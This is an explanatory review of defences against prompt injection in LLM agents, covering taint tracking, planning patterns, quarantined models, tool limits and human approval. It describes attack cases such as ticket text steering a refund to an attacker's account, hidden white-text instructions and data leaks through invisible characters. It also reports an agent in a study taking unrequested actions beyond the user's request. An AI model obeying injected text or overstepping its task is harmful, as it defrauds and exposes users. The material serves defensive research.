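Nobody has to inspect these sequences to block the unsafe ones, though. Suppose that one of the five tools reads web pages, two are sensitive and two are harmless. A sequence is unsafe if a sensitive tool runs at any point after the page reader. Software between the model and its tools only has to remember whether the page reader has run. Until then, it allows all five tools. Afterwards, it refuses the two sensitive ones. The number of complete sequences it allows is

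4^10 + Σ_(k=1 to 10) 4^(k−1) × 3^(10−k) = 1,048,576 + 989,527 = 2,038,103.

4^10 is the number of sequences that never read a page. Each term in the sum is the number that first read a page at step k, with four other tools available at each earlier step and three permitted tools at each later one. About 21% of all sequences pass, and the software never lists any of them.

This works because the software can detect a violation when the model requests the sensitive tool. It has a full record of the run so far and doesn't have to predict later steps. NVIDIA's *Enforcing Access Boundaries for Agentic AI Workflows in Enterprise Infrastructure Platforms* (2026) similarly recommends access limits at each tool, because a workflow with a cycle may have infinitely many paths.

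The check can block a call that the user's task needs. If an agent reads Hartwell's website and then tries to save the new address from the employee's note, the software blocks the save, although the opposite order would have worked. The agent therefore needs a way to arrive at an order that the check allows, and any such method should be judged by how many tasks the agent can still finish.

### Planning before reading

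Two more design patterns from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the model commit to its steps before it reads anything untrusted. They suit an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a list of tool calls from the user's request alone, such as reading today's calendar and then emailing the boss. The software runs the calls only after the list is complete. Suppose an outsider has sent a meeting invitation whose description contains an instruction to send the schedule to a different address. When this text enters the context, the plan already contains the boss's address and has no second email step, so the software sends one email, to the boss. However, the model writes that email with the invitation in its context, so the outsider can still change the body, for instance by making the model leave out a meeting.

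In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a program instead of a list. For the same request it might write:

```
schedule = read_calendar("today")
body     = quarantined_model("List the meetings and times", schedule)
send_email(to = boss, body = body)
```

The recipient is again safe and the body is again tainted. But the program also records where each value goes, so software can trace the taint before anything runs, as a designer does by hand for a fixed workflow. If the developer decides the body is too exposed, they could have ordinary code copy only the meeting times into it. An outsider could still add a false appointment, but could not add a sentence to the body.

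An agent that plans all its steps before acting becomes a fixed workflow for that request, so the safe-order rule applies to each plan. If the employee asks the agent to save the address from the note and to report on Hartwell's website, the plan can put the save first, and software can confirm that it does. As with any fixed workflow, the request itself must be free of untrusted text.

Choosing the tools beforehand without fixing their order gives weaker protection. In a defence called Tool Filter, the model starts by discarding the tools that the task doesn't need. In tests by Costa and colleagues, this cut successful injections from 152 to 20. Half of those 20 were in banking tasks. If a task needs the payment tool, that tool stays available to the attacker too, whereas a plan also limits how often the agent can use it.

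A program can also contain branches, which allow the implicit flows that Denning described. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a plan that sends an outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on a quarantined model's answer. A check on the data allows either number, but the outsider's text can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, and Dongol proves that this is a leak. CaMeL's strict mode also labels values with the conditions that led to them, which should prevent this leak, but Dongol leaves that mode to future work.

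Planning first doesn't help when the next step depends on text the model hasn't read yet, as in about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks.

### Hiding what the agent has fetched

Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES that chooses its steps as it goes but doesn't normally see untrusted text. When a tool returns a result, the software compares the label of each field with the label of the context. It shows the model any field that would leave the context's label unchanged, and replaces each of the others with a variable name while storing its contents in memory. For a list of emails, the model might see each date but a name such as "#read_emails_0.subject" in place of a subject line. The context stays trusted, so the model can still use sensitive tools.

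If the model needs information from a hidden field, it can query a quarantined model, whose answer becomes another variable. It can also call a tool named "inspect", which copies the hidden text into the context and permanently lowers the context's label. Because fetching a page is separate from reading it, FIDES can fetch the page at the start and inspect it after the last sensitive step, or never.

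The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The injected text contained instructions to call specific tools by name. The table gives the number of injections that succeeded and, from separate runs without attacks, the percentage of tasks each agent completed. The "basic" agent sees everything, and the "variables only" agent can neither inspect a variable nor ask a quarantined model about it.

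| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Variables only, no checks | 0 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 57.4 | 38.1 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks stop the attacks, and hiding untrusted data in variables recovers some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise block. Hiding alone is not enough if the model can inspect the variables, because it can then follow instructions it finds there, which happened 21 times. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES with checks completes about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with checks.

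Travel is the exception. Many travel tools can safely run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as they don't reveal anything confidential, so the checks don't reduce the number of travel tasks the basic agent completes. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the basic agent doubled to 16 points.

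The researchers produced the injection counts by correcting AgentDojo's scores. AgentDojo counted 160 successes against the unprotected agent and three against FIDES with checks. They removed cases such as a blocked call that AgentDojo had scored as a success.

The zeros are also partly due to how the researchers assigned labels: they marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A developer labelling a real mailbox doesn't know where attacks will appear and may miss a field. But if the labels are right, a persuasive attack does no better than a crude one, because the check doesn't depend on what the text says.

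FIDES failed some tasks that the checks should block, and others because the agent took an unnecessary step. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but the model listed all the channels anyway. This lowered the context's label and made a later call fail. The model could not foresee this because it had not been given the rules.

### Telling the agent about the rules

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with an agent called PRUDENTIA. It uses the same enforcement software as FIDES, but the model is given the label of its context, and each tool's description includes the rule that applies to it. Before revealing a variable, the model must call a planning tool, explain why it needs the text, and list the tools it will use afterwards. This lets the model plan to make a payment before reading an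 email that would block it. If the model plans badly and reads the email first, the software still blocks the payment.

PRUDENTIA can also prompt a person to endorse untrusted text. If the person agrees, the software relabels the text as trusted, and the model can read it without tainting the context. Suppose the user wants the agent to complete an emailed to-do list of ten items, each requiring a sensitive tool. If a person endorses the email, the agent can complete all ten items without further approval, instead of needing a person to approve ten separate calls.

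This makes safety depend heavily on one answer from the person. If the email contains an eleventh item in white text and the person doesn't notice it, the software will treat the attacker's instruction as trusted. Approving each call separately would at least give the person a chance to notice an unusual call.

When no sensitive call will follow, PRUDENTIA can read the text without asking the user. In one AgentDojo run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and the password-reset link from a recent email. The agent revealed the appointment descriptions, found two emails about the password, one from the company's own address and one from an aol.com address, and returned the link from the company's email without interrupting the user. One of the appointments could have contained an injected instruction to return a link from the aol.com email instead, and no rule would have stopped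 the agent from following it, because the software treats the reply to the user as harmless.

To measure how much human help an agent needs, Kolluri and colleagues count the calls in each run that break a rule and so require a person. For n tasks, let τ_i be the agent's run on task i, and let v(τ_i) be the number of such calls. The completion rate with at most k interventions per task is

TCR@k = (1/n) × |{i : τ_i solves task i and v(τ_i) ≤ k}|.

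The table gives TCR@0, the share of tasks that the agent finishes alone, as a percentage for AgentDojo. The basic agent in this comparison asks a person before every consequential call, as some coding assistants do.

| Model | Basic | Basic with label checks | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 38.4 | 50.3 | 42.5 |
| o3-mini | 24.3 | 35.5 | 50.1 | 59.1 |
| o4-mini | 32.8 | 42.5 | 53.2 | 59.4 |
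| GPT-5 | 35.1 | 43.4 | 57.1 | 72.7 |

PRUDENTIA beats FIDES with every model except GPT-4o, the only one of the four that doesn't reason at length before it answers. The gap is widest with GPT-5. With that model, PRUDENTIA needed an average of 7.3 interventions across all its completed tasks, compared with 41.3 for FIDES. Better models seem to be better at planning around the rules.

These models are now old, as are GPT-4o and o1 in the FIDES tests. Current OpenAI and Anthropic models might well complete more tasks. The models' age matters less for the security results, which depend more on the labels and checks than on the model.

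The researchers took these figures from runs without attacks. They argue that attacks can't succeed because the checks catch every forbidden call and a person would reject a bad one, but a tired person might approve it. The planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost about 0.4 cents for the basic agent with checks, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for PRUDENTIA, although the researchers hadn't tried to reduce the cost.

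They did run attacks on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of the websites GitLab and Reddit. Each of its 84 cases combines a harmless task with an injection in a post or an issue. The injections diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 29.2% of GitLab cases and 36.1% to 61.1% of Reddit cases, depending on the model. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which also needed no human help. With every model, PRUDENTIA completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent, because the injected text didn't confuse it. With o4-mini on Reddit, for example, completion rose from 36.1% to 63.9%.

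The only harmless tasks in WASP are posting a comment and upvoting a post. Both are data independent, so the agent never has to read untrusted text to choose its next step. Kolluri and colleagues report that FIDES did about as well as PRUDENTIA on them. The WASP results show that hiding untrusted text works in a browser, but they don't test PRUDENTIA's decisions about when to reveal it.

### Locking a tool at the right moment

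If an agent has to read untrusted text, another option is to lock its dangerous tools. Dongol analyses where this lock must go for agents that follow a plan while a monitor, which is separate software, allows or refuses each tool call. In Dongol's example, the agent can send messages and reads both an attacker's email and a secret.

| Placement | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, read the secret, lock sending | Leaks the secret |
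| Middle | Read the email, lock sending, read the secret | Can leak private data that the agent held at the start |
| Early | Lock sending, then read the email | Secure |

With a late lock, the model can follow the email's instructions after reading the secret and before the lock takes effect. A middle lock protects the secret, but between reading the email and the lock taking effect, the model can still send anything already in its memory, such as data from an earlier session. Meta's one-way switch is a middle lock, so it is safe only if the agent starts with no private data.

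Dongol's definition of "secure" compares the real agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. Two runs r_1 and r_2 of an agent, with different secrets, leak the difference if

Act(r_1) = Act(r_2) and Obs(r_1) ≠ Obs(r_2),

where Act is what the attacker does and Obs is what the attacker sees. In other words, the attacker behaves identically in both runs but can tell the secrets apart. The real agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can leak every difference that the real one can, possibly in response to a different message from the attacker.

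This definition permits disclosures that the user intended. Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who emails "send your calendar" learns nothing that a genuine meeting request wouldn't have revealed, so there is no leak. If the attacker also obtains a password reset code, that is a leak, because the reference agent would never send that code to anybody.

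Dongol proves a more general result about a monitor that removes tools automatically. If the agent's first read of untrusted text makes the monitor permanently remove every tool an injection could call, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. This removal is part of the read, whereas a middle lock fails because it is a separate step, which gives the model time to act.

The theorem assumes that each injected instruction makes a single call and that the model's moments of obedience follow a schedule set in advance. It doesn't cover a model that decides whether to obey after looking at the secret. The software around the model must also meet several conditions:

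- Every call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor.
- Text enters the context only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- The attacker can't see refused calls.
- Showing the user a reply has no effect that the attacker can see. A chat window that loads images automatically, as in EchoLeak, breaks this condition.
- A new session clears everything that the model retains from untrusted text, including any long-term memory.
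- The attacker can't write to a source that the plan treats as trusted. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders therefore doesn't qualify.

An agent that handles one request after another will eventually need its tools back. If the monitor returns the sending tool while the previous email is still in the context, an injection in that email can make the agent use it. Dongol proves that this loop leaks, and that returning the tool only at the start of a new session is safe if the model can't keep obeying injections forever.

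A limit on the number of calls can block injected calls if the agent makes its legitimate calls before it reads untrusted data. Suppose the monitor allows one message per run. If the agent sends its message before reading the email, the limit blocks every injected message. But if it reads the email first, an injection can make it send the attacker's message, and the limit then blocks the real one.

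Dongol wrote these proofs with help from Anthropic's Claude Code, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked them all, so the results are unlikely to contain a logical error. But they are about a mathematical model of an agent, and Dongol didn't test a real one. A monitor that refuses every call also satisfies the definition, so a developer has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

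The theorem applies only partly to NVIDIA's claim. It doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every call, because without a plan there is no reference agent to compare them with. It also covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply to raising Hartwell's credit limit, which leaks nothing, though a lock on the database tool would block that write too.

### Enforcing order in a web browser

A browser makes run-time checks harder because its tools are general. The same click command can follow a link or delete an account. A single page in an online shop can also mix the shop's prices with strangers' reviews and the customer's saved card number, so one label for the whole page would be either too strict or too lax.

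*SPIDES* asks website operators to label the parts of their pages, and asks users to list the sites whose labels they trust. On a shop's page, the agent would see the price but only variable names in place of the reviews and the card number. It can choose to read the card number and leave the reviews hidden. Once it does, its context contains information that only the user and the shop may read, so a later attempt to send data elsewhere faces a stricter check.

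The rules for a click depend on the site. On a trusted site, where the user may have an account, the software treats every click and form submission as consequential and requires that no untrusted text has influenced it. On other sites, a click counts only as sending data. The software asks the user about any action that breaks these rules, and it always blocks tools that run arbitrary code.

The researchers built 28 linked websites and used them to test 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed an unusually strong attacker. Whenever an injected instruction reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's choice with tool calls that carried out the attack. Six of the attacks planted false data instead, and for these the model responded normally.

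The tests used five models from 2026: the Sol and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any model. SOPGuard, which asks for approval only when data moves from one site to another, let through 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks. UCM, which hides untrusted text but doesn't track the short answers that a quarantined model extracts from it, let through 4.6% to 6.8%. All of UCM's failures came from false data.

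SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks when a person granted every approval request, averaging 1.84 approvals per completed task. With Claude Opus 5.5, it did better than an agent with no defence, which completed about 58%. Anthropic's safety filters sometimes stopped the undefended model when its input contained login details or phishing messages, and SPIDES avoided some of those refusals by hiding this material from its main model.

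Although 41 of the 56 tasks were data independent, the models chose to reveal hidden text one to three times per task on average. SPIDES cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, roughly twice as much as the undefended agent.

The result depends on labels that ordinary websites don't yet carry. The researchers labelled their own 28 sites. They compare this labelling to adding accessibility information, which many operators already provide. But an operator who mislabels a review as trusted would let the reviewer steer the agent. The tests also assume that the user always recognises a bad request for approval.

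### How much of the level 3 claim survives?

NVIDIA is right that nobody can list a free-running agent's paths in advance and rearrange them. An agent that plans before it reads is a weak counterexample because it can no longer revise its plan, so it arguably isn't at level 3. FIDES and PRUDENTIA are better tests because their models still choose each step as they go.

The basic agent with label checks works much like the taint tracing that NVIDIA recommends for level 3. With GPT-5, it finished 43.4% of AgentDojo's tasks on its own, while PRUDENTIA finished 72.7% with the same model and rules. PRUDENTIA did better because it hides text and chooses a better moment to read it. Order therefore matters at level 3, and the agent can find a workable order itself for many tasks.

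However, the 72.7% overstates what ordering achieved. The basic agent, which had to ask before every consequential call, still finished 35.1% of the tasks alone, so roughly a third of the tasks require no consequential call and have nothing to reorder. In the remaining tasks, about 38 percentage points, PRUDENTIA acted on its own and stayed within the rules. A cautious designer might still not accept some of these, because PRUDENTIA uses the same rules as FIDES, which don't check where the account number for a bank transfer came from.

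## What can be done when no safe order exists?

Suppose a customer of an online lamp shop opens a support ticket to report that her $60 lamp, order 4417, arrived broken and to ask for a refund. The shop's software reads the ticket and can call one sensitive tool, refund(order, amount, account). The ticket starts the run and the refund depends on the ticket's contents, so the workflow meets two of the four conditions that rule out a safe order.

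In the simplest design, one model reads the ticket and writes the refund call. Anyone who can get text into a ticket can tell the model to send $5,000 to an account of their choice. The designer can't stop the ticket from affecting the refund, but can limit what the ticket can change.

### Have a model without tools read the ticket

The dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe it, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. An orchestrator, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. A refund takes four steps:

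1. The privileged model asks for the order number, the amount and the account.
2. The quarantined model reads the ticket and answers. The orchestrator stores the answers and gives the privileged model only their names: $ORDER, $AMOUNT and $ACCOUNT.
3. The privileged model writes refund($ORDER, $AMOUNT, $ACCOUNT).
4. The orchestrator replaces the names with the stored values and runs the tool.

The ticket can't make the privileged model call a different tool, because its text never enters that model's context. But the attacker can still alter every value in the call. If the ticket causes the quarantined model to return "$5,000" and the attacker's account number, the orchestrator will put both into the refund.

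The quarantined model can also leak whatever the developer shows it. Suppose the shop has it draft a reply from the ticket and the customer's file. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection can make a quarantined model hide private data in a draft, for example in invisible characters. If the model receives only the ticket, it has no private data to hide.

The four steps also refund every ticket, including one that is only about opening hours, because the privileged model receives only names. As in any data-dependent task, it needs some information about the text to choose the next step.

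### Restrict the answer

The least it can learn is a yes or a no. In FIDES, Costa and colleagues let the planner specify the type of answer it wants from the quarantined model. Constrained decoding then lets the quarantined model produce only tokens that fit the type. FIDES orders types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A bool (true or false) carries at most 1 bit, and an enum (a choice from a fixed list) with the options "refund", "replace" and "refuse" carries at most about 1.58. Each piece of data gets a label (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the security label and μ the type. Combining two pieces joins both parts:

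(ℓ₁, μ₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, μ₂) = (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, μ₁ ⊔ μ₂)

Combining an untrusted bool with an untrusted string gives an untrusted string, which the refund tool can reject. But the label doesn't record how many values were combined. Joining two bools gives a bool, so 20 yes/no answers about one ticket have the same label as a single answer.

Costa and colleagues show how to combine a small revealed answer with a larger hidden one. To add a meeting from an email to a calendar, their planner first learns only whether the email asks for a meeting. A second query extracts the details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar unread. The shop could write its refund in a similar way:

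```
damaged = ask(ticket, "Does the customer report a damaged item?", type = bool)
if damaged:
    order = ask(ticket, "Which order?", type = one of this customer's orders)
    refund(order)
```

The list of orders comes from the shop's database, and this version of the tool itself looks up the amount and the account. An instruction to pay $5,000 now has no effect, because neither question is about an amount.

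But even one bit can do harm, as with the fraud check on invoices. A customer whose lamp is fine can collect $60 by claiming that it broke or by adding an instruction to answer "true".

Costa and colleagues consider a Boolean unlikely to carry a prompt injection, which seems right, since the word "true" contains no instruction. However, they left constrained decoding out of the agent they tested on AgentDojo because most of its tasks didn't need it. Their attack results therefore don't measure this part of the design.

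### Read each ticket separately

If the shop processes 200 tickets in one batch, a single ticket could contain an instruction to approve all the others. The map-reduce pattern, a special case of the dual-LLM pattern, prevents this. In the map step, a separate quarantined model call reads each document. The reduce step combines the answers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest combining them with ordinary code that tolerates tampering with individual answers. A model with tools can also combine them if software first confirms that no answer can contain an injection, for example by accepting only numbers.

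The agent that finds invoices and emails them to the accounting department uses this pattern, so a malicious file can't make it send other files to the attacker. But the restricted answer doesn't make the file safe. The model that sends the email has to attach the files without reading them, or an injection in a matching file will reach a model with tools. The accounting department may also pay a false invoice that the agent forwards.

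For refunds, the pattern stops one ticket from approving another, but a wrong "yes" costs the shop $60 rather than just producing an unwanted attachment. An attacker can still get roughly as much as a dishonest customer could by lying to a clerk. The model may be easier to exploit repeatedly, because wording that works once may work from hundreds of accounts, while a clerk would probably become suspicious after reading the same story ten times.

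### Read the ticket in a temporary branch

A developer who uses the dual-LLM pattern has to build the two roles into the system. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, instead let an ordinary agent create a quarantine when it needs one:

1. The agent fixes the form of the answer, such as an order number and a reason from a fixed list.
2. It starts a child branch, which receives a copy of the conversation so far and the same security label.
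3. The child reads the ticket, which lowers the child's label but not the main run's.
4. The software checks that the answer has the right form, passes it to the main run and discards the child's conversation.

The form can include yes/no values, numbers within set limits and choices from a list, but not free text. The child has to inherit the main run's label, because an agent could otherwise escape a restriction on private data by opening a branch. Discarding the branch doesn't undo actions the child has already taken, such as sending an email.

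The check covers only the answer's form, so a ticket can still make the child choose "damaged" from the list when the lamp is fine. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge this and let the developer decide whether the main run may treat such an answer as trusted. Unless the developer does, the answer stays untrusted and the refund tool can reject it.

Researchers tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash on two benchmarks. AgentThreatBench has 24 tasks based on OWASP's agent risks, and Bench-Corp has 20 office scenarios that the researchers designed. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. On unprotected agents, 40.0% to 69.2% of the AgentThreatBench attacks succeeded when a prompt encouraged the models to follow instructions they found in data.

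APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the AgentThreatBench runs, compared with 83.3% to 97.5% for the standard unprotected agent, though the two were scored slightly differently. On Bench-Corp, it completed 87% to 91%, almost as many as an unguarded version of the same agent. Without branching, GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate on Bench-Corp fell from 88.0% to 56.5%, but still no attack succeeded. The checks on tool calls were therefore enough to stop the attacks on this benchmark, and branching let the agent finish more of its work.

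Bench-Corp favours APPA because the team designed it to exercise APPA's features. The 1,320 runs also repeat only 44 tasks, so the zero result is weaker evidence than it would be from 1,320 different tasks.

### Limit the refund tool

Ordinary code can limit what a refund does, whichever model reads the ticket. The shop can start by removing the destination account from the refund call and always refunding the card that paid for the order. An outsider who gets instructions into someone else's ticket then can't collect the money. The code should not use the card now on file, because an agent that can also edit customer records could change it before issuing the refund. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly warn that an agent that can only find and move files can still move a sensitive file to a public drive.

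The code also has to check that the order belongs to the customer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a customer might trick a support chatbot into returning another customer's order. They suggest asking for the customer's login before the action, or blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session.

Next, the code can take the amount from the order record, which limits this refund to $60, and allow only one refund per order. APPA enforces rules like this by recording each completed action and blocking a second one. A lost confirmation can still lead to a second payment, so Kravchenko and colleagues recommend idempotency keys, unique codes that let the payment service recognise a repeated request.

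The shop could also make refunds reversible by paying in store credit that it can cancel until the customer spends it, or by holding each payment for two days. A delay helps only if somebody checks the payment in the meantime, and it makes honest customers wait too.

Limits on each refund don't limit the total. Dishonest customers with 300 orders between them could still take $18,000 in refunds of $60 each. A daily limit of $2,000 would stop them after 33 refunds, but honest customers would then get no refunds for the rest of the day.

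Similar limits work for tools that don't handle money. Meta describes a travel assistant that may open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it constructs itself. This prevents the assistant from putting private data into an address and sending it to an attacker's server.

### Ask a person to approve the refund

NVIDIA treats approval at the time of use as a last resort. When the model requests a refund, for example, the software shows the call to a person and runs it only if that person agrees. Each approval covers a single call, whereas endorsement in PRUDENTIA clears a whole text.

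The best argument for approval is that a clerk can investigate whether the lamp is broken by asking for a photo, phoning the customer or looking at her earlier claims. None of the other remedies can establish this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that reviewing an email on a desktop computer is a fairly small burden for a user who asked for it, though reviewing it by voice is harder. They add that even a vigilant user can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

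The argument against asking users for approval is that people often agree without checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, which suggests they read plans more closely.

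Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own code.

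Participants in a smaller study did better but still missed many actions that overstepped the user's request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Some may have welcomed the extra actions, so the figure may include approvals that weren't mistakes.

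Another group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. This cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but about 60% of the unrequested actions went through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and, even with fewer prompts, approved most of the actions they were asked about.

The contents of the approval prompt also matter. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injection makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the request alone doesn't reveal the problem.

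They had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about such requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The call, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
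| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. For a clerk with 200 refunds a day, switching from the short description to the consequence version would raise reviewing time from 54 minutes to 1 hour 51 minutes. Real reviewers might do worse than these volunteers, because unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary work and people may stop looking for them.

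Some people avoid approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Actions ran with automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files in 31, with some reports counted in both groups. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating the agent's tools in a sandbox as a safe alternative to constant prompts, but one that needs new configuration for each added capability.

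An automated reviewer isn't clearly better than a human one. Anthropic's caught 89% of the dangerous commands in its own study, but Yan's results imply that automated review let through about 46% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than people who reviewed each one. The studies tested different reviewers on different actions, so their figures don't show how well a reviewer would judge refunds. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

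Human approval is useful for decisions that need evidence from outside the software, but it is too unreliable to be the only protection. Even the short prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues led people to stop 45% of unsafe requests. The shop should require approval only for refunds where a mistake would be expensive, and show the clerk the ticket, the order, earlier refunds and the exact tool call.

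### Combining the remedies

The shop can combine several of these remedies. A quarantined model processes each ticket, classifies whether the ticket reports damage and selects one of the customer's own orders. Ordinary code sets the amount, refunds the original card and blocks a second refund for the same order. A clerk reviews any refund above $100. The ticket requesting $5,000 can now lead to a refund of at most $60, and only to the person who bought the lamp. The shop still has to deal with customers who lie about damage, as it did before it used a language model.

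| Remedy | What it blocks | What remains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined model with references | Ticket text reaching the model that has tools | The attacker can choose values in the call | An extra model call, and the model with tools can't base decisions on the ticket |
| Typed answer | Free text and instructions in the answer | A false "yes" can trigger a refund | Details that don't fit the permitted answers |
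| Separate call for each ticket | One ticket changing the result of another | Each ticket can still produce a false answer about itself | A model call per ticket, and no model sees patterns across tickets |
| Temporary branch | The ticket's text restricting the rest of the main run | A false answer in the right form, and any action the branch took | Software that controls the model's context, and some unfinished tasks |
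| Limits on the tool | Wrong recipients, excessive amounts and repeat refunds | Wrong refunds within the limits | Staff have to handle unusual but legitimate refunds |
| Human approval | Whatever the reviewer notices | Reviewers approved 24% to 86% of unsafe or unrequested actions in the three studies | Median of 16 to 39 seconds per decision in the study by Hossain and colleagues, and some refused legitimate requests |
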